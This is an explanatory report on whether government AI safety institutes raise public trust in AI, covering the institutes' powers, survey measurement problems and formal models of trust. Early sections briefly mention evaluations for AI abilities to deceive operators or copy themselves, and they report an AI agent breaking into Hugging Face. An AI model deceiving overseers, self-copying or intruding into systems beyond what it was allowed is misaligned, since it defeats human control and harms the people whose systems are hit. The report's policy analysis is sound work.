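# Do AI Safety Institutes Raise Public Trust in AI?

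## What safety institutes are and why they are expected to build trust

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests and studies advanced AI models, usually without power to block them. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and other governments in Europe, Asia, North America and Australia followed. Politicians have given several reasons for having these institutes, and a recurring one is that people will trust AI more, and so use it more, if someone other than the companies has checked it.

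Surveys could in principle test the claim that AI safety institutes raise public trust in AI. In practice this is difficult, partly because the institutes differ in their powers and several have changed their names, their place in government or the risks they look for.

| Place | Start | Names and resources |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025. Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million |
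| United States | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. $10 million in March 2024 |
| Japan | February 2024 | AI Safety Institute, with about 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024 | AI Safety Institute, previously the Digital Trust Centre (2022). S$10 million a year |
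| European Union | May 2024 | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Canada | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute. CA$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | AI Safety Institute, with a planned staff of at least 30 |
| India | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Safety Institute, a hub working through universities and firms |
| France | January 2025 | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) |
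| Australia | Announced November 2025 | AI Safety Institute. A$29.9 million over four years |

The American body has had three names in three years. The Commerce Department announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The later change to CAISSI followed President Trump's order that federal agencies replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The new name appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a report of 12 October 2026. A pollster who asks Britons or Americans today about their "AI Safety Institute" is therefore using an outdated name.

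### What the institutes do, and what they cannot do

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave its new institute a mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. An evaluation is a structured attempt to find out what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The institute planned to examine whether models could help criminals and weapons makers, whether they could cause social harms such as bias and manipulation, and how easily an attacker could break their safeguards. It would also look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

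Developers of the most closely watched models give the institute access before release, under voluntary agreements. They frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American centre. Some testing takes place in classified settings. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 assessments and all five leading American developers had signed up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

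Much less of this reaches the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The American centre does publish some work on its website, including assessments of two Chinese models that anyone can download (NIST's of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a later one of Z.ai's GLM-5.2) and guidance for people who run evaluations. The British institute publishes research, a report on trends in advanced AI and a free testing tool called Inspect. All of this is useful to specialists, but someone wondering whether to rely on the chatbot on their phone would have to go looking for it and might not find a test of that chatbot.

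The UK government wrote in the founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator" and would take no responsibility for release decisions, and that its evaluations would not designate any system as "safe". It also warned that evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do. None of this has since changed in law. In August 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not rule out binding rules if voluntary testing proved inadequate, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported. When Narayan announced further plans in October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

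An institute that tests models by invitation can also lose access to them. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them, and The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* repeated the account. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the British institute was testing again by 12 October, starting with models that included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. For some weeks, then, the institute could not examine some of the newest models, although it was supposed to reassure the British public about them.

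The American centre has no veto either. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2026, lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before they share it with other trusted partners, but expressly rules out treating this as a licensing requirement. Tom's Hardware noted that, as of May 2026, the centre also lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed a law to establish it. A government may still have powers that its institute lacks. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. People who hear that "the government" stopped a model could easily assume, wrongly, that the testers have that power.

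The EU AI Office belongs to the same international network as the institutes but, unlike them, is a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover and restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In a letter quoted by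 Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, campaigners had already told the Commission that the regime's credibility depends on it using penalties where they are warranted.

Institutes differ across the ten places that have them, so a study of their effect on trust cannot count having one as a single treatment. If trust rose in the EU after August 2026 and stayed flat in Britain, the difference might be due to fines and provide very little evidence about the effect of testing.

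### Where public trust was a stated aim

It is fair to judge safety institutes by whether they raise public trust only if they were given that goal, and the evidence that they were is more mixed than the common argument suggests.

Sunak (2023) announced the British institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, arguing that society should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework" and promising the British people "peace of mind". Both phrases offered reassurance about the government's protections, but Sunak did not predict that people would come to trust AI systems more. The founding paper, published a week later, does not include public trust in AI among the institute's aims or functions. It mostly uses the word "trust" when discussing false content that could weaken trust in information, or the institute's role as a "trusted intermediary" through which companies and governments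 could share what they know. Ministers expected that making advanced AI safer would "pave the way" for wider use, but they did not say that this would happen by raising public trust.

Others supplied that step at the time. In *Academy responds to Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Natasha McCarthy of the Royal Academy of Engineering responded to Sunak's speech by saying that ensuring safety means creating "the markers of trust" that enable adoption. By February 2025 the government was making the same argument. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that renamed the institute, it promised to "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy". It is a little odd that the same release narrowed the range of worries the institute would address, by taking "safety" out of its name and announcing that it would not focus on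 bias or freedom of speech. The institute's current mission, as stated on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, with no mention of the public.

By contrast, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, showed an advisory committee slides in June 2024 that listed four words: "Safety", "Trust", "Innovation" and "Adoption" (NIST, 2024). She may have meant that safety produces trust and trust leads to use. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, made a shorter version of this case when the institute released its strategic vision that year, saying "Safety fosters innovation" in the U.S. Department of Commerce release. A year later, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* created CAISI and made the centre responsible for voluntary standards, national security testing, assessing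 foreign systems and defending American companies against foreign regulation. The statement contains no aim concerning public trust, and neither does the current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The clearest statement of the idea comes from Australia. Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, wrote that by working openly and responsively the institute would "reinforce public confidence in both AI and the institutions responsible for its governance". Unlike the British and American versions, this claim can be checked more or less as it stands, because it specifies what people are expected to become more confident in and why. The effect depends on openness, so an institute that worked in secret would not be expected to have it.

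Britain's founding paper did not mention the hope of raising public trust, but Britain has stated it explicitly since 2025, and Australia did so that year. The United States expressed it in outline in 2024, but it has been absent from American policy since June 2025. Because officials no longer describe raising trust as CAISI's job, a flat trend in American trust would not show that CAISI had failed at its job. It would still count against the general argument that government testing reassures people.

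### What it would mean for an institute to raise trust

Trust here means willingness to rely on a person, body or technology that one cannot check for oneself. A passenger who steps into a lift without inspecting the cable trusts the lift. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. Customers may trust a garage because its staff are friendly and its car park is full, even though it skips brake checks and is not trustworthy. They may also distrust a careful garage because of a rumour.

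The counterfactual is what would have happened without the supposed cause, which here means what trust would have been without the institute. If someone takes a tablet and their headache is gone an hour later, the tablet's effect is the difference between how they feel and how they would have felt without it. The headache might have gone away by itself, and nobody can directly observe how the person would have felt without the tablet. A confound is another cause that could produce the change or hide it. If a café puts up a new sign in the week a heatwave starts and sells twice as many cold drinks, the heat may explain the increase. If roadworks had closed the street that week, sales might not have risen even if the sign worked well.

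With these terms, the question of whether AI safety institutes raise public trust in AI becomes three questions: whether trust rose, whether the institute caused the rise, and whether the rise was deserved.

Whether polls show a rise in trust depends on what people were asked to trust. Ayres and Charlton had both AI and its overseers in mind, and a country's public could easily come to trust one more and the other less.

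Causation is harder to establish, because governments usually launch institutes amid other news about AI. Sunak announced the British institute in a speech that also warned of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and, in the most extreme case, the loss of human control over AI, and the government published its analysis of those risks the same day. Anyone who first heard of the institute then also heard of the dangers. In Europe, the AI Office gained its power to fine only days after the first reported case of an AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. As Soares described, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. A survey taken in June 2026 and repeated in September would measure the combined effect of the new powers and the intrusion. Trust might fall between the two dates even if the AI Office had done some good, because it might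 have fallen further without the office. Trust might also rise for reasons unrelated to oversight, for instance because more people had used a chatbot and found it helpful.

Opinion polls can't show whether a rise in trust was deserved, because that depends on the AI systems and the quality of the checking. If people take "tested by the government" to mean "safe", they are drawing a conclusion that the UK government declined to draw in 2023, and they trust AI more than the evidence supports. The same can happen when a check covers less than people assume. For example, a British job applicant might worry less about bias in automated CV screening because a state institute tests AI, but bias has been outside that institute's focus since February 2025.

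## How public trust in AI is measured

Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they infer it from survey answers or from what people do. Two reasonable ways of asking about trust can give results more than ten percentage points apart, and that gap is probably larger than any increase in trust we should expect from a testing institute.

### What people are asked to trust

The object of trust is what a question asks people to trust. Questions about AI can ask about at least four objects: AI systems, the companies that make them, the government as regulator, and a named body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI, argues that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are "not interchangeable".

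The polling company Ipsos asked about three of these objects of trust in a survey of 30 countries in spring 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, 55% of respondents trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data.

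Trust in the three can change in different directions even when the levels are similar. Suppose an institute finds that a popular chatbot leaks private conversations, and publishes the finding. People who read about it may trust the institute more for finding and reporting the fault, and trust the chatbot and its maker less. The hope that institutes will raise trust in AI depends on trust transfer, in which trust in one body leads to trust in something it oversees or vouches for. A survey can check for this only if it measures trust in both.

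"AI" can also refer to different systems. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) had 405 Chinese users rate the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT separately. They measured cognitive trust (judging the system competent and reliable) separately from affective trust (feeling attachment and goodwill toward it). People who trusted institutions more also tended to have more affective trust in DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's advantage was smaller among those who trusted institutions less. A single question about "trust in AI" would have combined the two products and the two kinds of trust into one number.

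### Types of question

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people whether they agree with a statement, such as "I trust artificial intelligence to not discriminate" from Ipsos's 2025 survey. This is cheap and easy to repeat, but it is open to agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement whatever it says. In the same survey, 53% agreed that AI products make them excited and 52% agreed that AI products make them nervous, so at least 5% agreed with both. Many people do feel both ways, but some of those who agreed with both statements may have done so because of agreement bias.

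Researchers can check for agreement bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 55% of one half agree that they trust AI and 60% of the other half agree that they do not, the wording is affecting the answers. Agreement bias matters less for trends than for levels. If it inflates each year's result by the same eight points, the level is eight points too high, but the change from year to year is still right as long as the wording stays the same.

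On a confidence scale, people rate how much they trust something, for example from 0 to 10. This shows differences in how strongly people trust it that a yes-or-no question would miss, but someone has to decide which scores count as trust.

A forced-choice question asks people to pick which body should oversee AI, such as the government, companies or independent experts. The answers only rank the bodies, so one can come first even if hardly anyone trusts it, as long as people trust the others even less. One body's share of the answers can also rise only if another's falls. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, avoided these problems in 2025 by asking people in 25 countries about the European Union, the United States and China separately, so a respondent could trust all three to regulate AI, or none.

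Multi-item scales break trust into parts, usually competence (whether an organisation can do its job), benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it is honest). In 2017, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Eva Knies published such a scale for government organisations, with statements such as that a municipality "is expert" and "acts in the interest of citizens". Other researchers can substitute another body. *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)* did so for a federal government, asking for example whether it "has sufficient expertise to lead the country". Researchers could easily adapt the scale to a safety institute, but the public may not be able to answer it.

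Adding survey items does not always improve a measure of trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) combined three items into an index of trust in government on AI. The first was a rating from 1 to 7, and the other two were statements to agree or disagree with. The paper acknowledged that those two might measure how competent people think the government is at regulating, rather than how much they trust it, so it also reported an analysis using the first item alone. The distinction matters for safety institutes because someone might believe that an institute employs excellent scientists and still not rely on it, perhaps because it can't stop an AI release.

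The parts of trust can also be hard to separate. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used an eleven-item scale of trust in AI that borrows its three parts from a theory of trust between people. Two of those parts, benevolence and integrity, had a correlation of 0.966 after correction for measurement error, where 1 would mean that they were the same thing. A common test treats two parts as distinct only if each is tied more closely to its own questions than to the other part. The scale failed this test because the parts' ties to their own questions were 0.814 and 0.899, both below 0.966. Respondents apparently judged a chatbot's character as a whole, without treating "it cares about us" and "it is honest and reliable" as separate matters. A finding that an institute raised belief in AI's integrity but left belief in its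 benevolence unchanged would therefore deserve some suspicion.

### A worked case: the OECD's six expectations

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, added a set of AI questions to its 2025 survey on trust in public institutions. It asked people to think about how government agencies could use AI in the future, and to rate from 0 to 10 how confident they were that the agencies would achieve six outcomes. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts scores of 6 to 10 as confident, 5 as neutral and 0 to 4 as not confident. The averages across member countries were:

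| Expected outcome of government use of AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People have more faith that AI will make government efficient than that it will make government fair, open or careful with their data. A single question about trusting the government with AI would not have shown this difference. An institute that tests for security flaws might affect the result in the last row but not the one in the second.

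The cut-off at 6 also hides some changes. A person who goes from 5 to 6 adds to the confident share, but a larger rise from 6 to 10 does not affect it. If an institute mainly made mildly confident people more confident, the published percentages would stay about the same. Average scores would show the change, so a study of institutes should report them alongside the percentages.

The OECD then sorted people by how many of the six outcomes they were confident about. The largest group, 35%, were confident about none, and the OECD labels them "very skeptical". The label is too strong for some of them, because someone who gave the neutral answer, 5, all six times would also be in this group. Such people may be fairly common. Between 9% and 11% chose "don't know" on each outcome, and the share reached about 25% when neutral answers were included. The OECD reads this as a sign that many people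 are uninformed or can't form a judgment. A new institute might win over people who have no view more easily than people who actively distrust AI in government, but the label puts both in one group.

Surveys that ask different questions sometimes produce the same result. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked people directly whether they trust the government with data collected about them through digital tools and AI, and 32% agreed. The table shows the same figure for protecting personal information.

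The OECD's questions measure trust in government's own use of AI. Someone who distrusts the tax office's algorithms might be satisfied with how the same government regulates chatbot companies, or the reverse. The questions would therefore be a poor test of whether an institute makes people trust commercial AI.

### American answers to similar questions

Three surveys asked Americans in 2025 about their government and the regulation of AI. Stanford HAI reports the results of all three:

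| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Whether people trust the government to regulate AI responsibly | 31% trust |
| Pew | Whether people trust the United States to regulate AI effectively | 44% trust, 47% do not |
| Civic Health and Institutions Project | Whether federal regulation of AI will go too far or not far enough | 41% not far enough, 27% too far, about a third not sure |

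The Ipsos and Pew figures are 13 points apart, even though both organizations interviewed people in the spring and opinion had little time to change between the surveys. The difference in wording may explain part of the gap. "Responsibly" suggests motives and "effectively" suggests ability, and an American could easily think that the federal government is able to regulate AI but would do it in the interests of its friends. The surveys also differed in other ways, including how they found respondents, so comparing them can't show how much the one word contributed. An experiment that randomly assigned people one word or the other could measure its effect.

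Anyone who took the Ipsos figure as "before" and the Pew figure as "after" would report a 13-point rise in trust that never took place. The mistake is easy to make because press coverage tends to call both figures "trust in government to regulate AI".

The third question, from the Civic Health and Institutions Project's survey of all 50 states, included a "not sure" option, which about a third of respondents chose. Only about 9% of Americans gave neither answer to Pew's question. The questions also differ in substance, so not all of that gap comes from the answer options. The 50-state survey also shows that some people lack confidence in government because they expect it to do too little, while others expect it to do too much. An institute without legal powers might reassure the second group but confirm the fears of the first.

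### What people do

Researchers can ask people whether they trust AI or look at how much they use it, but growing use does not necessarily mean growing trust. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of opinion research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that what people think about a thing, how they feel about it and how they act are separate, and that one does not translate directly into another. The review drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, and found that the vast majority were about what people know or believe.

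People may use AI without trusting it. An employer may require it, or a phone update may add an AI assistant that the owner never asked for. A student may use a chatbot because everyone else in the class does, but check every answer. A tool that is often wrong can still be worth using for low-stakes jobs. So use can grow because AI gets cheaper, better or harder to avoid, while trust falls because people see more of its mistakes or read more about its risks.

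Surveys of employees suggest that a fair number of people in the West use AI without trusting it. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for a 2025 study. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the results, about half of employees in most North American and European countries used AI at work regularly, but only 40% to 48% trusted it. In India, China and Nigeria, more than 80% used it regularly and trust was similarly high. Countries with more use therefore tended to have more trust.

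Self-reported use has a further weakness, because people can only report the AI they notice. When Pew asked Americans how often they interact with AI, their answers probably left out some of the AI in navigation apps and recommendation feeds.

Asking people whether they would rely on AI measures something between their opinion of it and their behaviour. *From tools to thieves* (2025) measured "trust" by asking whether AI will be accurate, have a positive effect on most people and be safe to use. It separately measured "willingness to adopt" by asking whether people would rely on AI's information, depend on its decisions, give it personal information or share their feelings with it. Since trust is a willingness to rely, the adoption questions come closer to measuring it than the "trust" questions, which measure whether people think AI is trustworthy.

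### Who answers

For a probability sample, researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses, and then try to persuade them to take part. Opt-in samples come from people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually online and for small rewards. Pollsters select or weight these respondents to match the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting corrects only for traits the pollster knows about. People who enjoy filling in online surveys may also be more comfortable with AI than others of the same age and education, and weighting would miss that. Pew recruits its American panel at random, while Ipsos relies mainly on opt-in panels for its international surveys. This difference may also help explain the 13-point gap.

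The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, use the more expensive method. The second wave of their survey, reported in Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?*, covered 3,513 people from a random-probability panel. It deliberately included large numbers from groups that a standard sample can miss, among them 962 people with low digital skills and 1,319 on low incomes. Among the general public, 39% were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. People on low incomes were more concerned about every technology in the survey. A sample with too few people from these groups would understate public concern.

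Huang and colleagues recruited through a Chinese online survey platform and accepted only people who had used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product in the previous three months. Most were young, and many were students. The sample is reasonable for comparing two chatbots, because the respondents knew both, but it is a poor measure of how much the Chinese public trusts AI.

Measuring changes in trust requires a tracker, a survey that repeats the same questions at intervals, ideally with the same kind of sample. Dreksler and colleagues list a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field, along with too little use of validated measures. Even careful surveys change between waves. The first wave of the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey covered Great Britain and asked about 17 uses of AI, while the second added Northern Ireland and asked about eight. These changes had good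 reasons, including the arrival of chatbots, but they leave fewer questions to compare over time.

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

All of these methods assume that people have an opinion to report, but people sometimes answer without having one. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

The best-known demonstrations use invented laws. In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill reported that 70% of Americans had given an opinion on a "Metallic Metals Act" he had made up, but later researchers could find no record of how he did the survey and treat it as an anecdote. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati tested the idea properly by asking people whether they agreed that the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of this research, reports that 33% took a side on an invented law in one of their Cincinnati-area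 surveys. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 26% to 31% of a national sample offered opinions on two real but extremely obscure pieces of legislation.

The answer options strongly affected how many people gave an opinion. HuffPost recounts that Bishop's team suspected people did not want to admit ignorance, so in one experiment it offered the option of not having thought much about the issue. The share with an opinion on the imaginary act fell from 24% to 4%. When HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question online during Barack Obama's presidency with an "unsure" option, 15% gave an opinion. The effect extends beyond fake laws. Smith reports that an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 points. If a tracking survey added the option halfway through, positive and negative opinions would both appear to fall sharply.

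Smith's review suggests that survey answers about fictitious laws are often more orderly than random guesses. People work out a meaning from the words in the question and then apply a general view. Schuman and Presser found a similar pattern when they asked about the Monetary Control Act, a real but obscure law on bank regulation. Many of its supporters seem to have reasoned that they were against inflation and that this sounded like a law against inflation. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse had proposed that people without opinions answer more or less at random, which would mostly add noise to the results. He had found that many Americans changed sides on policy questions between interviews while the overall totals hardly moved.

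Political names give respondents an even stronger clue. In the HuffPost experiment, a second group read that President Obama wanted to repeal the Public Affairs Act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. A third group read that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, and 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans.

People may well answer survey questions about a safety institute by guessing from the wording, because such an institute is technical, fairly new and far from everyday life. Someone who has never heard of the "AI Safety Institute" can still reason that safety is good and that an institute sounds serious. The name "AI Security Institute" gives different clues, even if the staff and the tests are the same. An American question that described the country's centre as part of the Trump administration might mostly measure what people think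 of Trump.

Because these answers follow general views, a shift in those views can look like an effect of the institute's work. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 50 have heard of an institute and 300 others rate it anyway. If the institute does excellent work and trust among the 50 rises by 20 points, 10 more people trust it, and the overall rating among all 350 rises by about 3 points. If instead a popular new government takes office and the 300 become 4 points more trusting of anything official, 12 more people trust the institute, and the overall rating rises by almost the same amount.

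Pollsters can reduce the problem by first asking whether people have heard of the institute and by offering "don't know" as an answer. Some people choose "don't know" because they are torn between the options, not because they have no view. In a survey on wind energy that Smith cites, interviewers judged that this was true of 45% of the "don't know" answers. Researchers can also ask about an invented institute alongside the real one. If 40% trust the real institute and 35% trust the invented one, most of the trust in the real institute has little to do with anything it has done.

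## Why an institute might raise trust, lower it or change nothing

A safety institute can raise public trust in AI only if it does something worth knowing about, people hear of it, they then judge the institute competent and independent, and that judgment leads them to trust AI or its makers more. If any of these steps fails, trust stays where it was, though it can fall if people hear about the institute's work and come away more worried about AI.

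### From a test to a more trusting public

To raise public trust, an institute needs results it can show people. Confidential tests don't reassure people who can't see the findings, and an institute that loses access to new models, as Britain's did for some weeks in 2026, has no current results to offer.

People then have to notice the institute. *Conditional Values* draws on a survey of 40,960 people in 24 countries, about 12% of whom said they had not heard of AI. Those people can't have heard of an institute that tests it, and many of the others probably haven't either.

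People who do hear of the institute may have a low opinion of it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* treats perceived competence as the most relevant part of trust when government regulates AI. But a competent institute can still look compromised, because it relies on companies for access and gets its money from ministers who want AI to grow.

The step from trusting the institute to trusting AI is the hardest to establish, because the influence may run the other way. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) describe this problem for genetically modified food in Britain in *Trust in Risk Regulation*. People may accept a technology because they trust its regulators, or they may say they trust the regulators because they already accept the technology. If the second explanation is true of AI, a better institute would do little to raise public trust in AI, even in a country where trust in one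 always accompanies trust in the other.

Fewer people remain at each step between hearing of an institute and trusting AI more because of it. Suppose 20% of people have heard of an institute, half of them think it is competent and independent, and a third of that half trust AI more as a result. Trust in AI then rises by about 3 percentage points, a rise that a change in question wording could easily hide.

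### Trust transfer and its rival

The last step depends on people's trust in the institute carrying over to the AI it tests. Some evidence is consistent with this. For example, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that people in Taiwan who have more confidence in government and companies also tend to be more accepting of AI. *Conditional Values* calls this the stewardship pathway, because people welcome AI when they expect legitimate institutions to steer it.

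The same paper describes a rival pathway, substitution, in which people welcome AI because they distrust the humans it might replace. Someone who thinks local officials take bribes may prefer that a machine decide on building permits. In a 2024 study cited in the paper, Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar found that distrust of other humans can go with more trust in AI to moderate online content. Whether this extends to governments is an open question, and the survey behind *Conditional Values* can't settle it because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace a particular institution. The paper proposes an experiment that would keep the AI's abilities the same and vary who deploys it and how closely humans oversee it.

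The two pathways imply opposite effects for an institute. Under stewardship, a visible and respected government tester makes AI more acceptable. Under substitution, it could make AI less attractive to people who liked AI for its distance from officials, because officials are now involved. Every country has people who would react in each way, so an institute could change many people's views while barely changing the national average.

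### A model of trust and controversy

A chain of four steps leaves out feedback. A scandal lowers trust, and the level of trust may affect how much attention the next scandal gets. In *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, Lai, Liang and Huang (2026) model this loop mathematically for AI in public decision-making to find out when trust recovers from a shock and when it keeps moving away from its old level.

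Their full model follows many people who influence one another. If everyone is alike, it reduces to three equations:

T(next) = a·T + (1 − a)·T₁ + b·S

H(next) = γ·H + α·T + β·S

S = μ + H

T is a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 2, and S is the amount of controversy they perceive. The number a, between 0 and 1, is how much other people influence them. The remaining weight, 1 − a, goes to T₁, the trust they started with. Controversy lowers trust, so b is negative. H is the memory of past controversies, and a fraction γ of it remains after each step. The number β is how strongly one controversy contributes to the next, α is the extra attention that comes with higher trust, and μ is a steady supply of new controversies.

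Now suppose a scandal knocks trust below its resting level. Subtracting the resting values from the equations removes T₁ and μ, which are constants, and leaves a rule for how the gap changes at each step. The gap closes only if both values of λ below are smaller than 1 in absolute size:

λ = ½ [a + γ + β ± √((a − γ − β)² + 4αb)]

The link between trust and controversy was weak in the paper's simulations, so this meant that γ + β had to stay below about 1. Trust recovered if people forgot controversies quickly enough and one controversy wasn't too likely to set off another. For example, take a = 0.65, b = −0.03, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, all within the range of the simulations. With β = 0.4, the larger λ is 0.89, and about a third of the gap remains after ten steps. With β = 0.55, the larger λ is 1.05, and the gap grows by more than half in ten steps.

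T₁ does not appear in the condition, so a very trusting public can fail to recover from a scandal, and a sceptical one can stay steadily sceptical. An institute that only raised people's initial trust would lift the resting level without helping trust recover after bad news. One that investigated incidents quickly, so that a single failure did not lead to months of rumours, might lower β, though a poll in a quiet year could show little of that benefit. These are guesses about what an institute would change. Lai and colleagues stress that only evidence can show which part of the model a real policy affects.

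Lai and colleagues' model separates the level of trust from its ability to recover because all its effects are linear and its structure is fixed. It assumes that people's influence on each other does not change, that new controversies arrive at a constant rate, and that the coefficients stay the same. If a severe scandal made people permanently more sensitive to the next one, a single shock could push a stable public into an unstable state, but this cannot happen in the model. When Lai and colleagues let the rate of new controversies increase with trust, recovery became very slightly faster.

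They also assume that α is not negative, so that more trust brings more controversy, reasoning that people pay more attention to the failures of things they rely on. This slows any fall in trust, because people pay less attention to failures as their trust declines. If distrustful people looked for scandals instead, trust would recover more slowly. The paper's numbers come from random draws for five or ten simulated people, with no survey data. The model is most useful as a reason to measure how quickly trust recovers as well as how high it is.

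### A game between users, developers and regulators

That model has no regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes regulators as one of three groups in a game. Users decide whether to trust and use an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. Within each group, people copy those who are doing better.

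Let x be the share of users who trust AI, y the share of developers who build safely and z the share of regulators who enforce. The gain from each choice, compared with its alternative, is:

| Choice | Gain |
|---|---|
| A user trusts AI | B·(y + ε(1 − y)) |
| A developer builds safely | u·x·z − c |
| A regulator enforces the rules | −k − v·x·(1 − y) |

A user gains B from safe AI and a fraction ε of B from unsafe AI, where ε is negative if unsafe AI does net harm. A developer loses c by making its AI safe and u if a regulator punishes it. A regulator loses k by enforcing the rules, plus v if it punishes an offender.

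Regulating properly always leaves regulators worse off, so they learn to cut corners. Developers then face no penalty and stop paying for safety, and heavier fines don't help because nobody imposes them. Users avoid unsafe AI if it would harm them, but use it if it is still better than nothing.

Rewarding regulators for catching offenders helps only some of the time. In some runs of the game, the rewards led regulators to enforce the rules and developers to comply. Regulators then had nobody left to catch and became lax, and unsafe products returned. Trust was more stable when users could see each regulator's record and refused AI overseen by a lax one. Regulators in this game receive funding only when people adopt AI, so lax regulators then lose money. If all users behave this way and all developers are safe, a regulator with funding of 4 and enforcement costs of 0.5 gains 3.5 by enforcing.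 If enforcement costs 5, the regulator loses 1 and stops enforcing. Users who check regulators' records then adopt less AI than users who don't would, because they are waiting for proper regulation that regulators don't provide.

Alalawi and colleagues cite Britain's spending on its AI Safety Institute as an example of building the capacity to assess advanced models. But the British and American institutes fit the game poorly. They can't fine anyone, so u is zero unless bad publicity acts as a fine, and when u is zero a developer never gains by paying for safety. Governments fund the institutes whether or not people adopt AI. In the game, many regulators copy the more successful ones, but a country usually has only one institute. The point that applies best to the institutes is that users need some way to tell a good tester from a bad one, which is hard when most results are confidential.

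Several of the same researchers later used a more realistic model of trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. One type of user in the model checks a product every time until it has behaved well for several rounds in a row, then makes only spot checks, and goes back to constant checking after a bad result. If a customer checks from the start, an unsafe developer keeps them for only one round, but it earns money in every round from a customer who never checks.

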